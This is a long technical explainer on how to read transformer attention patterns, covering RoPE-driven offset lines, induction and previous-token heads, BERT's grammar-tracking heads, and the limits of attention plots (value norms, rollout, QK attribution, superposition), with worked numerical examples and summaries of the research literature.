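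Take one pair of entries, which RoPE rotates by $\theta$ per token. Let $\varphi$ be the angle from the key to the query before rotation. At positions $i$ and $j$, RoPE turns the query by $i\theta$ and the key by $j\theta$, so the angle between them becomes $\theta(i-j) + \varphi$. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Writing $\Delta$ for the distance $i - j$ and adding up all the pairs gives

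$$s(\Delta) = \sum_\ell a_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell \Delta + \varphi_\ell)$$

where $a_\ell$ is the product of the two lengths in pair $\ell$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The score is a sum of waves and depends only on distance. To make it peak at an offset of $D$, the head needs $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell D$ in every pair, because all the cosines then equal 1 at that distance. In other words, the query must be the key rotated back by $D$ steps.

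An invented previous-token head has three pairs, which turn by 1, 0.5 and 0.05 radians per token. Each wave has a height of 5. The query is the sixth token of a text, so it can attend 0 to 5 tokens back.

| Distance | Fast wave | Medium wave | Slow wave | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 4.39 | 4.99 | 12.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 4.39 | 4.99 | 12.08 | 0.05 |
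| 3 | −2.08 | 2.70 | 4.98 | 5.60 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −4.95 | 0.35 | 4.94 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −3.27 | −2.08 | 4.90 | −0.45 | 0.00 |

The previous token's score is 2.92 higher than each of its neighbours' scores. Softmax turns this difference into a weight ratio of about 18 to 1, so the previous token gets a weight of 0.90 and each neighbour gets 0.05.

The slow wave has almost no effect here, because it changes by only 0.1 over the whole range. The previous token would still get 0.90 of the attention without the slow wave, but only 0.46 without the fast one.

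Gemma 7B seems to have learned a similar solution. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the lengths of the model's queries and keys in each pair of dimensions, which limit how much that pair can affect the score. The slowest-rotating pairs were generally the longest. In the first layer, two heads stood out for using the fastest pairs: head 5, a diagonal head, and head 8, a previous-token head. In a diagonal head, the query and key already point the same way before rotation, so the score peaks at distance 0.

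The paper also proves that RoPE can make the score peak at any chosen distance. A head with no position signal can't reliably produce a diagonal or a previous-token line. In a text that repeats a single token, all its keys would be identical, so every position would get the same score.

### Offset lines in three large models

Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation on Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 500 prompts from a benchmark of long documents, cut each to 6,000 tokens, and applied the slash score described earlier, with its threshold of 0.1. All three models had slash-dominant heads, with offsets below 5. The paper's definition includes offset 0, so diagonal heads also count.

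The lines remained when 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary replaced the documents. For most of the heads, the average weight on the line stayed about the same or rose, and it rarely fell below half its original value. Since random tokens don't form sentences, these heads can't depend on grammar or meaning to find their targets.

Cheng and colleagues then checked whether queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens. They stacked a head's queries, before rotation, into a table with one row per token. If all the rows point in the same direction, the table has rank one. They measured the share of the table's total squared size that a single direction could account for, and did the same for the keys. In each model, at least one of these two shares averaged more than 90% for the offset heads and was lower for other heads.

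The tokens' vectors in the residual stream varied much more than their queries and keys, so the query and key matrices must remove most of the differences. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, they can do this because the token vectors all point partly in the same direction, which the offset heads pick out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in Qwen mainly to large bias vectors, which the model adds to every query and key.

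The explanation is approximate because the finding was only that at least one of the two tables was close to rank one. If the keys are nearly constant but the queries differ, each query token can have its own set of waves, and the line may vary in strength from row to row.

They also tested the waves directly. They divided Qwen2.5-7B's 64 frequencies into fast, medium and slow groups, stopped the rotation for six frequencies at a time, and measured the lines again. Stopping fast frequencies weakened the lines most, followed by medium and then slow ones, as in the invented example.

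Cheng and colleagues proved that training can produce a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer transformer. The proof assumes that token vectors share a common direction and that the waves add up to something close to a single spike. It also fixes most of the weights and trains one layer at a time. The result shows that these conditions can be sufficient, but not that large models acquire their offset heads the same way.

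The nearly constant queries and keys may also be shared between heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weight matrices of a small RoPE model into simpler components. In one layer, a query component and a key component that are active on almost every token interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it. Heads that look like separate previous-token heads on a plot can therefore be parts of one mechanism spread over a layer. The heads seem to read largely different information from the previous token, although the evidence is weak.

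### Faint and repeated lines

Heads can also have lines at much larger offsets. Cheng and colleagues found faint ones, with average weights of about 0.001, in Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They searched only between offsets of 500 and 5,000, because language models attend more to nearby tokens and almost every head would meet such a low threshold at offsets below 10. These lines also persisted on random tokens, and the heads again had nearly constant queries or keys.

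One head in Qwen2.5 had several of these distant lines, but some of them may have no purpose. Waves repeat, so a head that favours one distance may also favour others by accident. In the invented example, the fast and medium waves nearly line up again 13 and 14 tokens back. The scores there are 13.1 and 13.4, higher than the 12.1 of the previous token's immediate neighbours, so this previous-token head would have two more lines on a longer text.

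*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) attributes evenly spaced lines to a single pair of entries that dominates the score. The lines are $2\pi/\theta$ tokens apart, where $\theta$ is the angle the pair rotates per token, so a pair that rotates by 1 radian per token produces a line about every 6.3 tokens. When the researchers moved a key's dominant entries to pairs that rotate faster, a pattern with one line became one with several. The lines faded at long distances.

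Adding frequencies makes accidental peaks rarer but can't eliminate them. *WavePrune* proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, the score comes arbitrarily close to its maximum at infinitely many distances. The paper calls the resulting lines "ghost" sub-diagonals and gives an example from a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B.

The WavePrune method removes a pair's contribution to the attention score beyond the distance at which the pair completes one full rotation. In the Qwen3-8B head, this removed the extra lines and kept the line at offset 1. Qwen3-8B's score on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, rose from 35.7 to 40.0, and four of the five models tested improved. The method changes every head, so these gains don't prove that the extra lines had been hurting performance. But they show that the models can work well without those lines, and a faint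 line far from the diagonal may be a by-product of RoPE.

Engineers use offset lines to speed up work on long texts. The lines help predict where a head's attention will fall, so software can skip most of the other entries in the table. *WavePrune* skips distant contributions from fast-turning pairs, which made prompt processing 1.15 times as fast and text generation 1.24 times as fast at a length of 32K tokens.

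### Reading an offset line

An offset line carries no information about the meaning of the text. A previous-token head connects "sat" to "cat" in "The cat sat down", but to "quietly" in "The cat quietly sat down". From the first sentence alone, a reader could easily conclude that the head links verbs to their subjects. Inserting a word is a quick way to check whether a head attends by position, and testing it on random tokens is more thorough. The head may still move meaningful information, such as that "cat" is an animal or a noun.

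A head can also use distance and content together. The Gemma 7B head described earlier, for example, attends to an apostrophe directly before the current token and otherwise to BOS. Barbero and colleagues found that it uses fast-turning pairs to detect an apostrophe exactly one place back, and they believe a slow-turning pair directs its attention to BOS the rest of the time. Its pattern has isolated bright squares at offset 1, where a previous-token head would have a continuous line. With random tokens, most of those squares would disappear, because few of the tokens would be apostrophes.

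## What patterns come from the content of the text?

In some heads, the bright squares move when the words change, unlike an offset line, which stays in place. These heads attend to tokens that match the current one in some way. The best understood is the induction head, which helps a model repeat earlier text. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears again, an induction head at the second "D" attends to the earlier "urs" and makes "urs" a more likely next token.

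### How an induction head finds its target

Induction heads rely on the previous-token heads described earlier. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of "D" into the vector at the first "urs", and does the same for every other token and its predecessor.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "D" carries the identity of "D". Its key matrix reads the records that the previous-token head left, so the query matches the key at the first "urs".
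3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "urs" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The second step is an example of K-composition, in which the output of one head shapes the keys of a later one. Let $e_j$ be a token's own vector and $M$ the previous-token head's matrix $W_O W_V$. After that head has acted, the vector at position $j$ is roughly $e_j + M e_{j-1}$. Ignoring layer normalization and anything earlier heads added at the query position, the induction head's score is

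$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K M\, e_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first term compares the current token with the key token. The second compares the current token with the one before the key token. In an induction head, the second term dominates and is largest when the tokens it compares are the same. A one-layer model has no second term, so it can't form induction heads this way.

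*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random text. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the attended token's probability (copying). An attention plot shows only prefix matching.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a test of this account on two-layer models without feed-forward networks. His team replaced the heads' patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the token after an exact match, and also to the first token) preserved about 65%. Letting the rule match two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The rule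 is therefore a good summary of the head, but about a quarter of the head's contribution depended on something else in the pattern.

An induction circuit also works when people build it by hand. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) wrote one into an otherwise random model of 127 million parameters, then trained the model on 30 million words. Its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started without the circuit.

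Some induction heads may produce the same pattern in another way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head in GPT-2 attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position vector. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one. This method changes the induction head's query instead of its keys, and it can't work in models that keep position out of the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. It did find two previous-token heads, L4H11 and L2H2, that affect the induction heads' keys.

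### The repeated-block test

The repeated text that distinguishes duplicate-token heads from diagonal ones is also the standard test for induction heads. It is a block of $L$ random tokens followed by the same block again. The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head that attends to any word likely to come next could look like an induction head.

A token at position $i$ in the second block has its earlier copy at $i - L$, so a duplicate-token head's line is at offset $L$. An induction head attends one place after that copy, at $i - L + 1$, so its line is at offset $L - 1$. Both lines move when the block length changes, but the line of a true offset head does not:

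| Head | Offset when $L = 25$ | Offset when $L = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 24 | 39 |
| Duplicate-token | 25 | 40 |
| Fixed offset of 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Fixed offset of 25 | 25 | 25 |

Testing one block length is not enough to distinguish an induction head from a fixed-offset head. Suppose $L = 25$, there is no BOS token, and both heads attend to the first token when they have no other target. The induction head attends to the first token for the first 25 rows, then from token 26 to token 2, from 27 to 3, and so on. A head with a fixed offset of 24 produces an identical plot. With $L = 40$, the fixed-offset head's line still leaves the first column at row 26, but the induction head's leaves it at row 41.

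The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, is the mean weight on the induction line. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-(L-1)}$$

Replacing $L-1$ with $L$ gives a duplicate-token score. Other versions of the test differ slightly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses a start token followed by four copies of the same 25 random tokens, so an induction head can have lines at offsets 24, 49 and 74.

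Fittschen and colleagues used blocks of 128 tokens and a threshold of 0.3. Their untrained model scored about 0.006, close to the 0.005 that uniform attention would give.

*Interpretability in the Wild* ran GPT-2 small on blocks of 100 random tokens. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads with the highest induction scores, and L3H0 and L0H1 were among the three with the highest duplicate-token scores. The test missed L0H10, which on web text attends mostly to the current token and, when that token is a repeated name, also to the name's earlier occurrence. Random tokens rarely contain a repeated name in a natural context, so a low score doesn't rule out a head that matches only certain kinds of words.

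A high induction score doesn't show what the head does with the match either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that two of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in an ordinarily trained model lowered the probability of the correct next token. Later heads' use of a duplicate-token signal also varies by task. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), they use it to identify which token to ignore in a task about names, and which token to copy in a task about coloured objects.

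On ordinary text, induction heads produce short diagonal segments rather than one long line. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which each repeated name produces one such segment. The segment's offset is one less than the distance between the two copies, so repeats at different distances produce segments at different offsets.

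### When induction heads appear in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models improved at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, then stayed there.

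They proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, and rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without feed-forward networks | Small models with them | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

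The causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning comes mainly from removing heads one at a time, which was done only in models of up to six layers. In the small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Another experiment changed the architecture so that each key blended in the previous token's key, which does the previous-token head's job. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

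For large models, the main evidence is that the two changes coincide, and Olsson and colleagues note that other kinds of heads that depend on earlier heads could be forming at the same time. Later work casts doubt on the stronger claim, at least for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes this ability to different heads, called function vector heads.

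The timing depends on how developers train the model. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect, and that two settings predicted the number of training tokens $N$ at which induction heads appear:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts per update and $C$ is their length in tokens. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 410 million for batches of 512. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But the small models in the 2022 study used about a million tokens per update. The formula gives roughly 360 million tokens for that size, and their induction heads took over a billion to form. The learning rate in those runs was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which may have slowed early training and explain part of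 the gap.

Induction heads also need training text in which copying helps prediction. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it each time. Induction heads failed to form when either frequency or reliability was too low, and reliability mattered more.

### Separators and grammar in BERT

Before researchers described induction heads, they looked for content-dependent patterns in BERT, mostly by comparing attention with grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each passage had a separator token between its two paragraphs and another at the end. In layers 6 to 10, these two tokens received more than half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 under uniform attention. Many of the deepest heads favoured full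 stops and commas. Attention to separators and punctuation appears as vertical lines, as it does for first-token sinks, but the lines move with those tokens.

Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to the separator probably serves as a "no-op", the same explanation that researchers later gave for attention sinks. From layer 5 onward, small changes in this attention had little effect on BERT's output. They also doubted that the separator stores a summary of the passage, because heads would then be expected to attend broadly from the separator to collect the information. Instead, over 90% of the attention from separators went to separators.

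To find attention heads that track grammar, they took the word each word attended to most as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word, and checked these predictions against newspaper sentences with hand-labelled grammar. They compared each head with the best fixed-offset rule, such as "always choose the next word".

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun ("the" and "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
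| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Verb and particle ("gave" and "up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The baselines change which results look impressive. The particle head is right 99.1% of the time, but always choosing the previous word is right 91.4% of the time. The direct-object head is less accurate, but it is much better evidence of sensitivity to grammar because it beats its baseline by more. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is no better than always choosing the next word.

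Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word. A duplicate-token head could also score about 52%, so only the remaining 13 points are evidence of anything beyond matching identical words.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, were more sceptical. They sorted BERT's patterns into five types: vertical, diagonal (their term for attention to the previous or next token), a mix of the two, blocks within one sentence, and "heterogeneous" patterns that varied with the input. They labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% to 61% depending on the task, and they treated it as an upper limit on the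 share of heads that could be tracking linguistic structure. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal patterns. Related words are often neighbours in English, so it was hard to tell whether these heads were tracking grammar or just position.

They had more success with semantic roles, such as the link between "agitated" and the person who feels that way. In 473 short sentences where the linked words were at least two tokens apart, two of the 144 heads gave these links average weights of 0.20 and 0.21, above the 99th percentile for all heads. Passing that threshold is weak evidence if it was calculated from the 144 averages, because the top one or two heads would then exceed it whatever the heads were doing.

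Kovaleva and colleagues then disabled each of the two heads by making its attention uniform. Accuracy did not fall on any task they tested. Two other heads did matter for comparing pairs of sentences. They gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences, much as a duplicate-token head would.

Later studies also weakened the link between how interesting a head's pattern looks and how important the head is. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) removed as much of BERT as possible while keeping its performance, and identified the heads that consistently survived. Survival had almost no correlation (0.015) with having a heterogeneous pattern, and many of the surviving heads had diagonal patterns. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the five-way classification after subtracting the part of each pattern that cannot affect the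 head's output. Vertical patterns became less common, block and diagonal patterns became more common, and the share of heterogeneous patterns hardly changed.

### From a pattern to a matching rule

When bright squares follow the words, a reasonable next step is to guess the rule that selects them and work out what each competing rule predicts for a new text. Take a causal model reading "the red cat sleeps, the black cat runs, the red cat". Suppose a head attends from the last "cat" to "sleeps". At least four rules fit:

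| Possible rule | Text that would test it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Attend a fixed distance back | Insert words before "the black cat" | The target changes to another word |
| Attend to the first verb | Replace "sleeps" with a random token | Attention moves to "runs" |
| Find "cat" and attend to the next token | Keep the original text | Attention splits between "sleeps" and "runs" |
| Find "red cat" and attend to the next token | Change the last "red" to "black" | Attention moves to "runs" |

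We can already test the third rule on the original sentence, because "cat" occurs twice before the end. If nearly all the attention goes to "sleeps", matching on "cat" alone is not enough to explain the pattern.

A control text should keep the layout of the original but remove the matching content. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used such controls with Llama-2-7B, on pairs of sentences that list places. Induction heads attended strongly to the repeated item when the second sentence matched the first, but not in the control sentences.

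A supposed grammatical head is best tested on sentences that put the same grammatical relation at different distances. The verb comes two words before its object in "she threw the ball" but three words after it in "the ball that she threw". A head in BERT that links objects to their verbs should attend from "ball" to "threw" in both sentences, while a head that always attends two words back would miss the verb in the second.

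## What does an attention pattern leave out?

An attention pattern doesn't show how large the attended vectors are, what they contain, why the head scored them as it did, or what other heads add at the same position. A reader needs this information to know what the head contributes to the model, and researchers can recover part of it by calculating other numbers from the same run.

### The size of what a head moves

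A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the length of each vector matters as much as its weight. Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second contributes more than five times as much, even though its square on the heatmap is nearly dark and the first token's is bright.

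Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight. Their method is called norm-based analysis, because a vector's length is also called its norm:

$$\| A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \| = A_{ij}\, \| f(x_j) \| \qquad\text{where}\qquad f(x_j) = W_O\,(W_V x_j + b_V)$$

The term $b_V$ is a bias that BERT adds to every value. The vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head's output would be if all its attention were on token $j$.

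They applied the method to BERT on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The lengths varied enough to matter. In a typical head, their standard deviation was 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The separator tokens, which receive so much attention in BERT's middle layers, turned out to contribute little. The tokens that attract the most attention tend to have short vectors exactly where they attract it:

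| Key token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attention to the separator is a "no-op", and it matches the short value vectors at BOS in causal models. BERT also takes less from common words than from rare ones, almost entirely because their vectors are shorter, so the attention weights barely show the difference. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight.

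Translation offers a stricter test, because there are reference alignments that record which words translate which. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the largest norm. They tried this with the attention from the step that produces the English word and with the attention from the next step, when the model takes that word as input. These are the error rates for the best layer, averaged over five training runs:

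| Measure | Step that produces the word | Step that takes it as input |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Norm | 41.4% | 25.0% |

Using norms helped in both columns, and the better result beats that of fast_align, a conventional alignment program that scored 28.4%. Moving to the next step helped more than switching to norms. In the earlier layers, a row shows the source word corresponding to the word the decoder has just received, so anyone who labels the rows with the words being produced will find the pattern noisy and may blame the head.

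Norms also leave out direction. Reversing the value of "Mary" in the first section's example nearly reversed the head's output, but it would not change the value's norm. Two long vectors can also cancel each other, so for a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the heads' contributions from a token before measuring the length. Even then, a later layer may not respond to a long vector, or may respond strongly to a short one.

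Some differences between patterns have no effect on a head's output. If the value of "cat" were the average of the values of "dog" and "fox", moving 0.2 of the head's attention from "cat" to the other two in equal parts would not change the output. Such overlaps are unavoidable when a text has more tokens than a value has entries, because the values are then linearly dependent. "Effective attention", mentioned in the previous section, removes the part of a pattern that cancels in this way, but it ignores the lengths of the remaining vectors.

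### Which words a vector contains

The label on a column names the token at that position. After the first layer, the vector at that position also contains information from other tokens, so a bright square in a late layer shows attention between two positions, not necessarily between the two words that label them.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, estimates the mixture by multiplying the patterns of successive layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one pattern $A^{(l)}$, then averages that with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

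$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

Take the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley" and two layers, each with a single previous-token head. The first token attends to itself. In both layers, and in their product, the matrices are

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ .5 & .5 & 0 \\ 0 & .5 & .5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad R = \hat{A}\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ .75 & .25 & 0 \\ .25 & .5 & .25 \end{pmatrix}$$

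Neither head attends from "ley" to "D", but rollout attributes a quarter of the final vector at "ley" to "D", whose contribution arrived through "urs".

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Telling BERT's Full Story* that rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks. Rollout also assumes that the residual connection supplies exactly half of every vector and that attention weights measure how much each token contributes, which makes it unreliable in models with a sink. If every token gives BOS 60% of its attention in every layer, rollout attributes 30% of each vector to BOS at each step. BOS attends only to itself, so none of that share returns to other tokens. After 12 layers, only $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%, is left for all the other tokens combined, even though BOS may have added almost nothing.

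Gradients can follow information through the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. Hidden token attribution measures how much a small change to each input vector $x_j^{(0)}$ would alter a later vector, and divides by the total. Pascual and colleagues applied it to the output of single heads in BERT, where $o_i$ is the head's weighted sum of values:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\big\| \partial o_i / \partial x_j^{(0)} \big\|}{\sum_k \big\| \partial o_i / \partial x_k^{(0)} \big\|}$$

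They used 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens, the number of entries in each of BERT's value vectors, to avoid the redundant weights described above. First they measured attribution to the vectors that enter the head's own layer. Its correlation with the attention weights was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. Then they measured attribution to the original input tokens. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

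Tracing attention back to the input also changes the familiar shapes. Heads in BERT's early layers attend mainly to earlier tokens and heads in its later layers mainly to later ones, as they also do in German and Arabic versions of BERT. After layer 4, the traced contributions come much more evenly from both sides, because the later tokens that heads attend to already contain information from earlier ones. Vertical and diagonal patterns fade into broad mixtures in which nearby tokens usually contribute most. Block patterns, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, stay visible up to layer 4, so until then the model has mostly mixed words within each sentence.

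The close agreement in the first measurement is weaker support for the method than it seems. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of $o_i$ with respect to a vector $x_j$ entering the layer is $A_{ij} W_V$, and its size is the attention weight times a constant. Dividing each size by their total then gives exactly the attention weight. The measurement therefore shows mainly that small changes to the inputs don't shift the weights much. Like attention weights, the method also ignores how large each input vector is, because the gradient does not depend on it. Kobayashi and colleagues make this objection to gradient methods in general.

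Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT stores general context in its separator and that heads collect it from there, whereas the norms suggest that heads take very little from the separator. Both can be true, because hidden token attribution makes the contributions to a head's output add up to 1 however small that output is. Its values could therefore describe the composition of a very small vector.

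### Why a token received its score

A plot shows that "Mary" attends to "Sue", but not which properties of the two tokens produced the high score. To answer this in part, one can write each query as the head's average query plus a remainder, and split each key the same way. This divides the score into four parts, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plots separately. The part from the average query and average key shows whether the head favours nearby tokens in general. The part from the average query and the key remainders shows which tokens attract attention whatever the query, and the part from the query and key remainders shows which pairs match.

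A fuller answer requires splitting the vectors into features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for some property of the text, such as "this token is a first name", and its activation is how strongly the property is present at a position. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a small number of directions chosen from a large dictionary. The vector at position $i$ then becomes

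$$x_i = \sum_f a_f(i)\, v_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f(i)$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, substitute this sum into the score formula. Because the formula multiplies one vector by the other, the score breaks up into one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature:

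$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

They call this QK attribution. One of their examples is a text given to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible, "Mary" features at the last token interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at "Sue". The second kind of feature is what a previous-token head would supply for an induction head. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other, and the constant part of the query favours names of any kind. With invented numbers, the score between the two tokens might break down like this:

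| Query side (last "Mary") | Key side ("Sue") | Strength of the match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary", activation 3 | "token after 'Mary'", activation 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| name of aunt or uncle, activation 2 | name of aunt or uncle, activation 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| constant part | name features | – | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **4.5** |

The strength of the match is $v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_g/\sqrt{d_k}$, and the pair's contribution to the score is this strength times both activations. Without the first pair, the score would be 1.5, and the weight of "Sue" relative to each other token would fall by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. An attention plot would show one bright square whichever of these reasons produced it.

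QK attribution explains scores, but the pattern also depends on how those scores compare with each other. A score of 4.5 gives "Sue" nearly all the attention if the other tokens score 0, and very little if one of them scores 9. So a square can be bright partly because some feature lowered another token's score. The method also gives negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the important ones by hand. RoPE complicates the formula because it makes the strength of a match depend on the distance between the tokens. The error terms can also be large enough to hide part of the explanation.

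The features in this method come from an autoencoder that knows nothing about attention. Query-key transcoders learn features specifically for reproducing a layer's attention patterns. In the version that nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes for GPT-2, one transcoder turns each token's vector into query features and another turns it into key features. Each head $h$ has its own vectors $u$ for combining the active features into an approximate query and key:

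$$\hat{q}_{i} = b^Q_h + \sum_f a^Q_f(i)\, u^Q_{f,h} \qquad \hat{k}_{j} = b^K_h + \sum_g a^K_g(j)\, u^K_{g,h} \qquad \hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\hat{q}_i \cdot \hat{k}_j}{8}$$

The 8 is $\sqrt{d_k}$ for GPT-2's 64-entry queries. Multiplying out the last formula again gives one term per pair of features. About 10 to 20 features are active on each token, with more in later layers. With 15 on each side, one square of one head's pattern involves 225 pairs. The method is therefore practical only if a few pairs dominate, which seems to happen at least sometimes. In one head that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* examines, most pairs barely interact and one interacts much more strongly than the rest.

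An earlier post, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, explains the reason for training on the patterns instead of the queries and keys themselves. Much of the variation in scores makes no difference after softmax. If the top score in a row is 5, a token whose score rises from −10 to −5 still gets a weight below 0.0001. A dictionary trained to rebuild every query and key accurately would use much of its capacity to represent differences like this one.

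### Behaviours spread over several heads

Even a complete account of one head may explain only part of a behaviour. Suppose one head gives half its attention to "cat" and half to "black" and copies both. A second head gives half its attention to "black" and half to BOS, and its OV circuit copies with the sign reversed. The two contributions from "black" cancel, so together the heads move information only from "cat" if BOS adds nothing. Neither pattern shows this, and averaging the two makes "black" look like the main target.

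Researchers at Anthropic call this kind of arrangement attention superposition. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to untangle it and presents the results as preliminary.

Their most ambitious attempt was a replacement layer. They trained a new attention layer with many more heads to imitate one layer of an existing model, hoping that each new head would do a single job. To encourage this, they penalised each head by

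$$\big( \| W_Q^\top W_K \|_* \; \| W_O W_V \|_* \big)^{\beta} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The range of $\beta$ is meant to separate unrelated rules without breaking up a single complicated one. Take ten rules like "keep … in mind", each with a norm of 1 in both circuits, and let $\beta = 0.75$. One head that held all ten would cost $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} = 31.6$, but ten separate heads would cost 10. An induction head that matches on ten directions and copies ten others would also cost 31.6. Splitting it into a head for each matching direction would require ten copies of the whole OV circuit, at a cost of $10 \times 10^{0.75} = 56.2$, so it stays in one piece.

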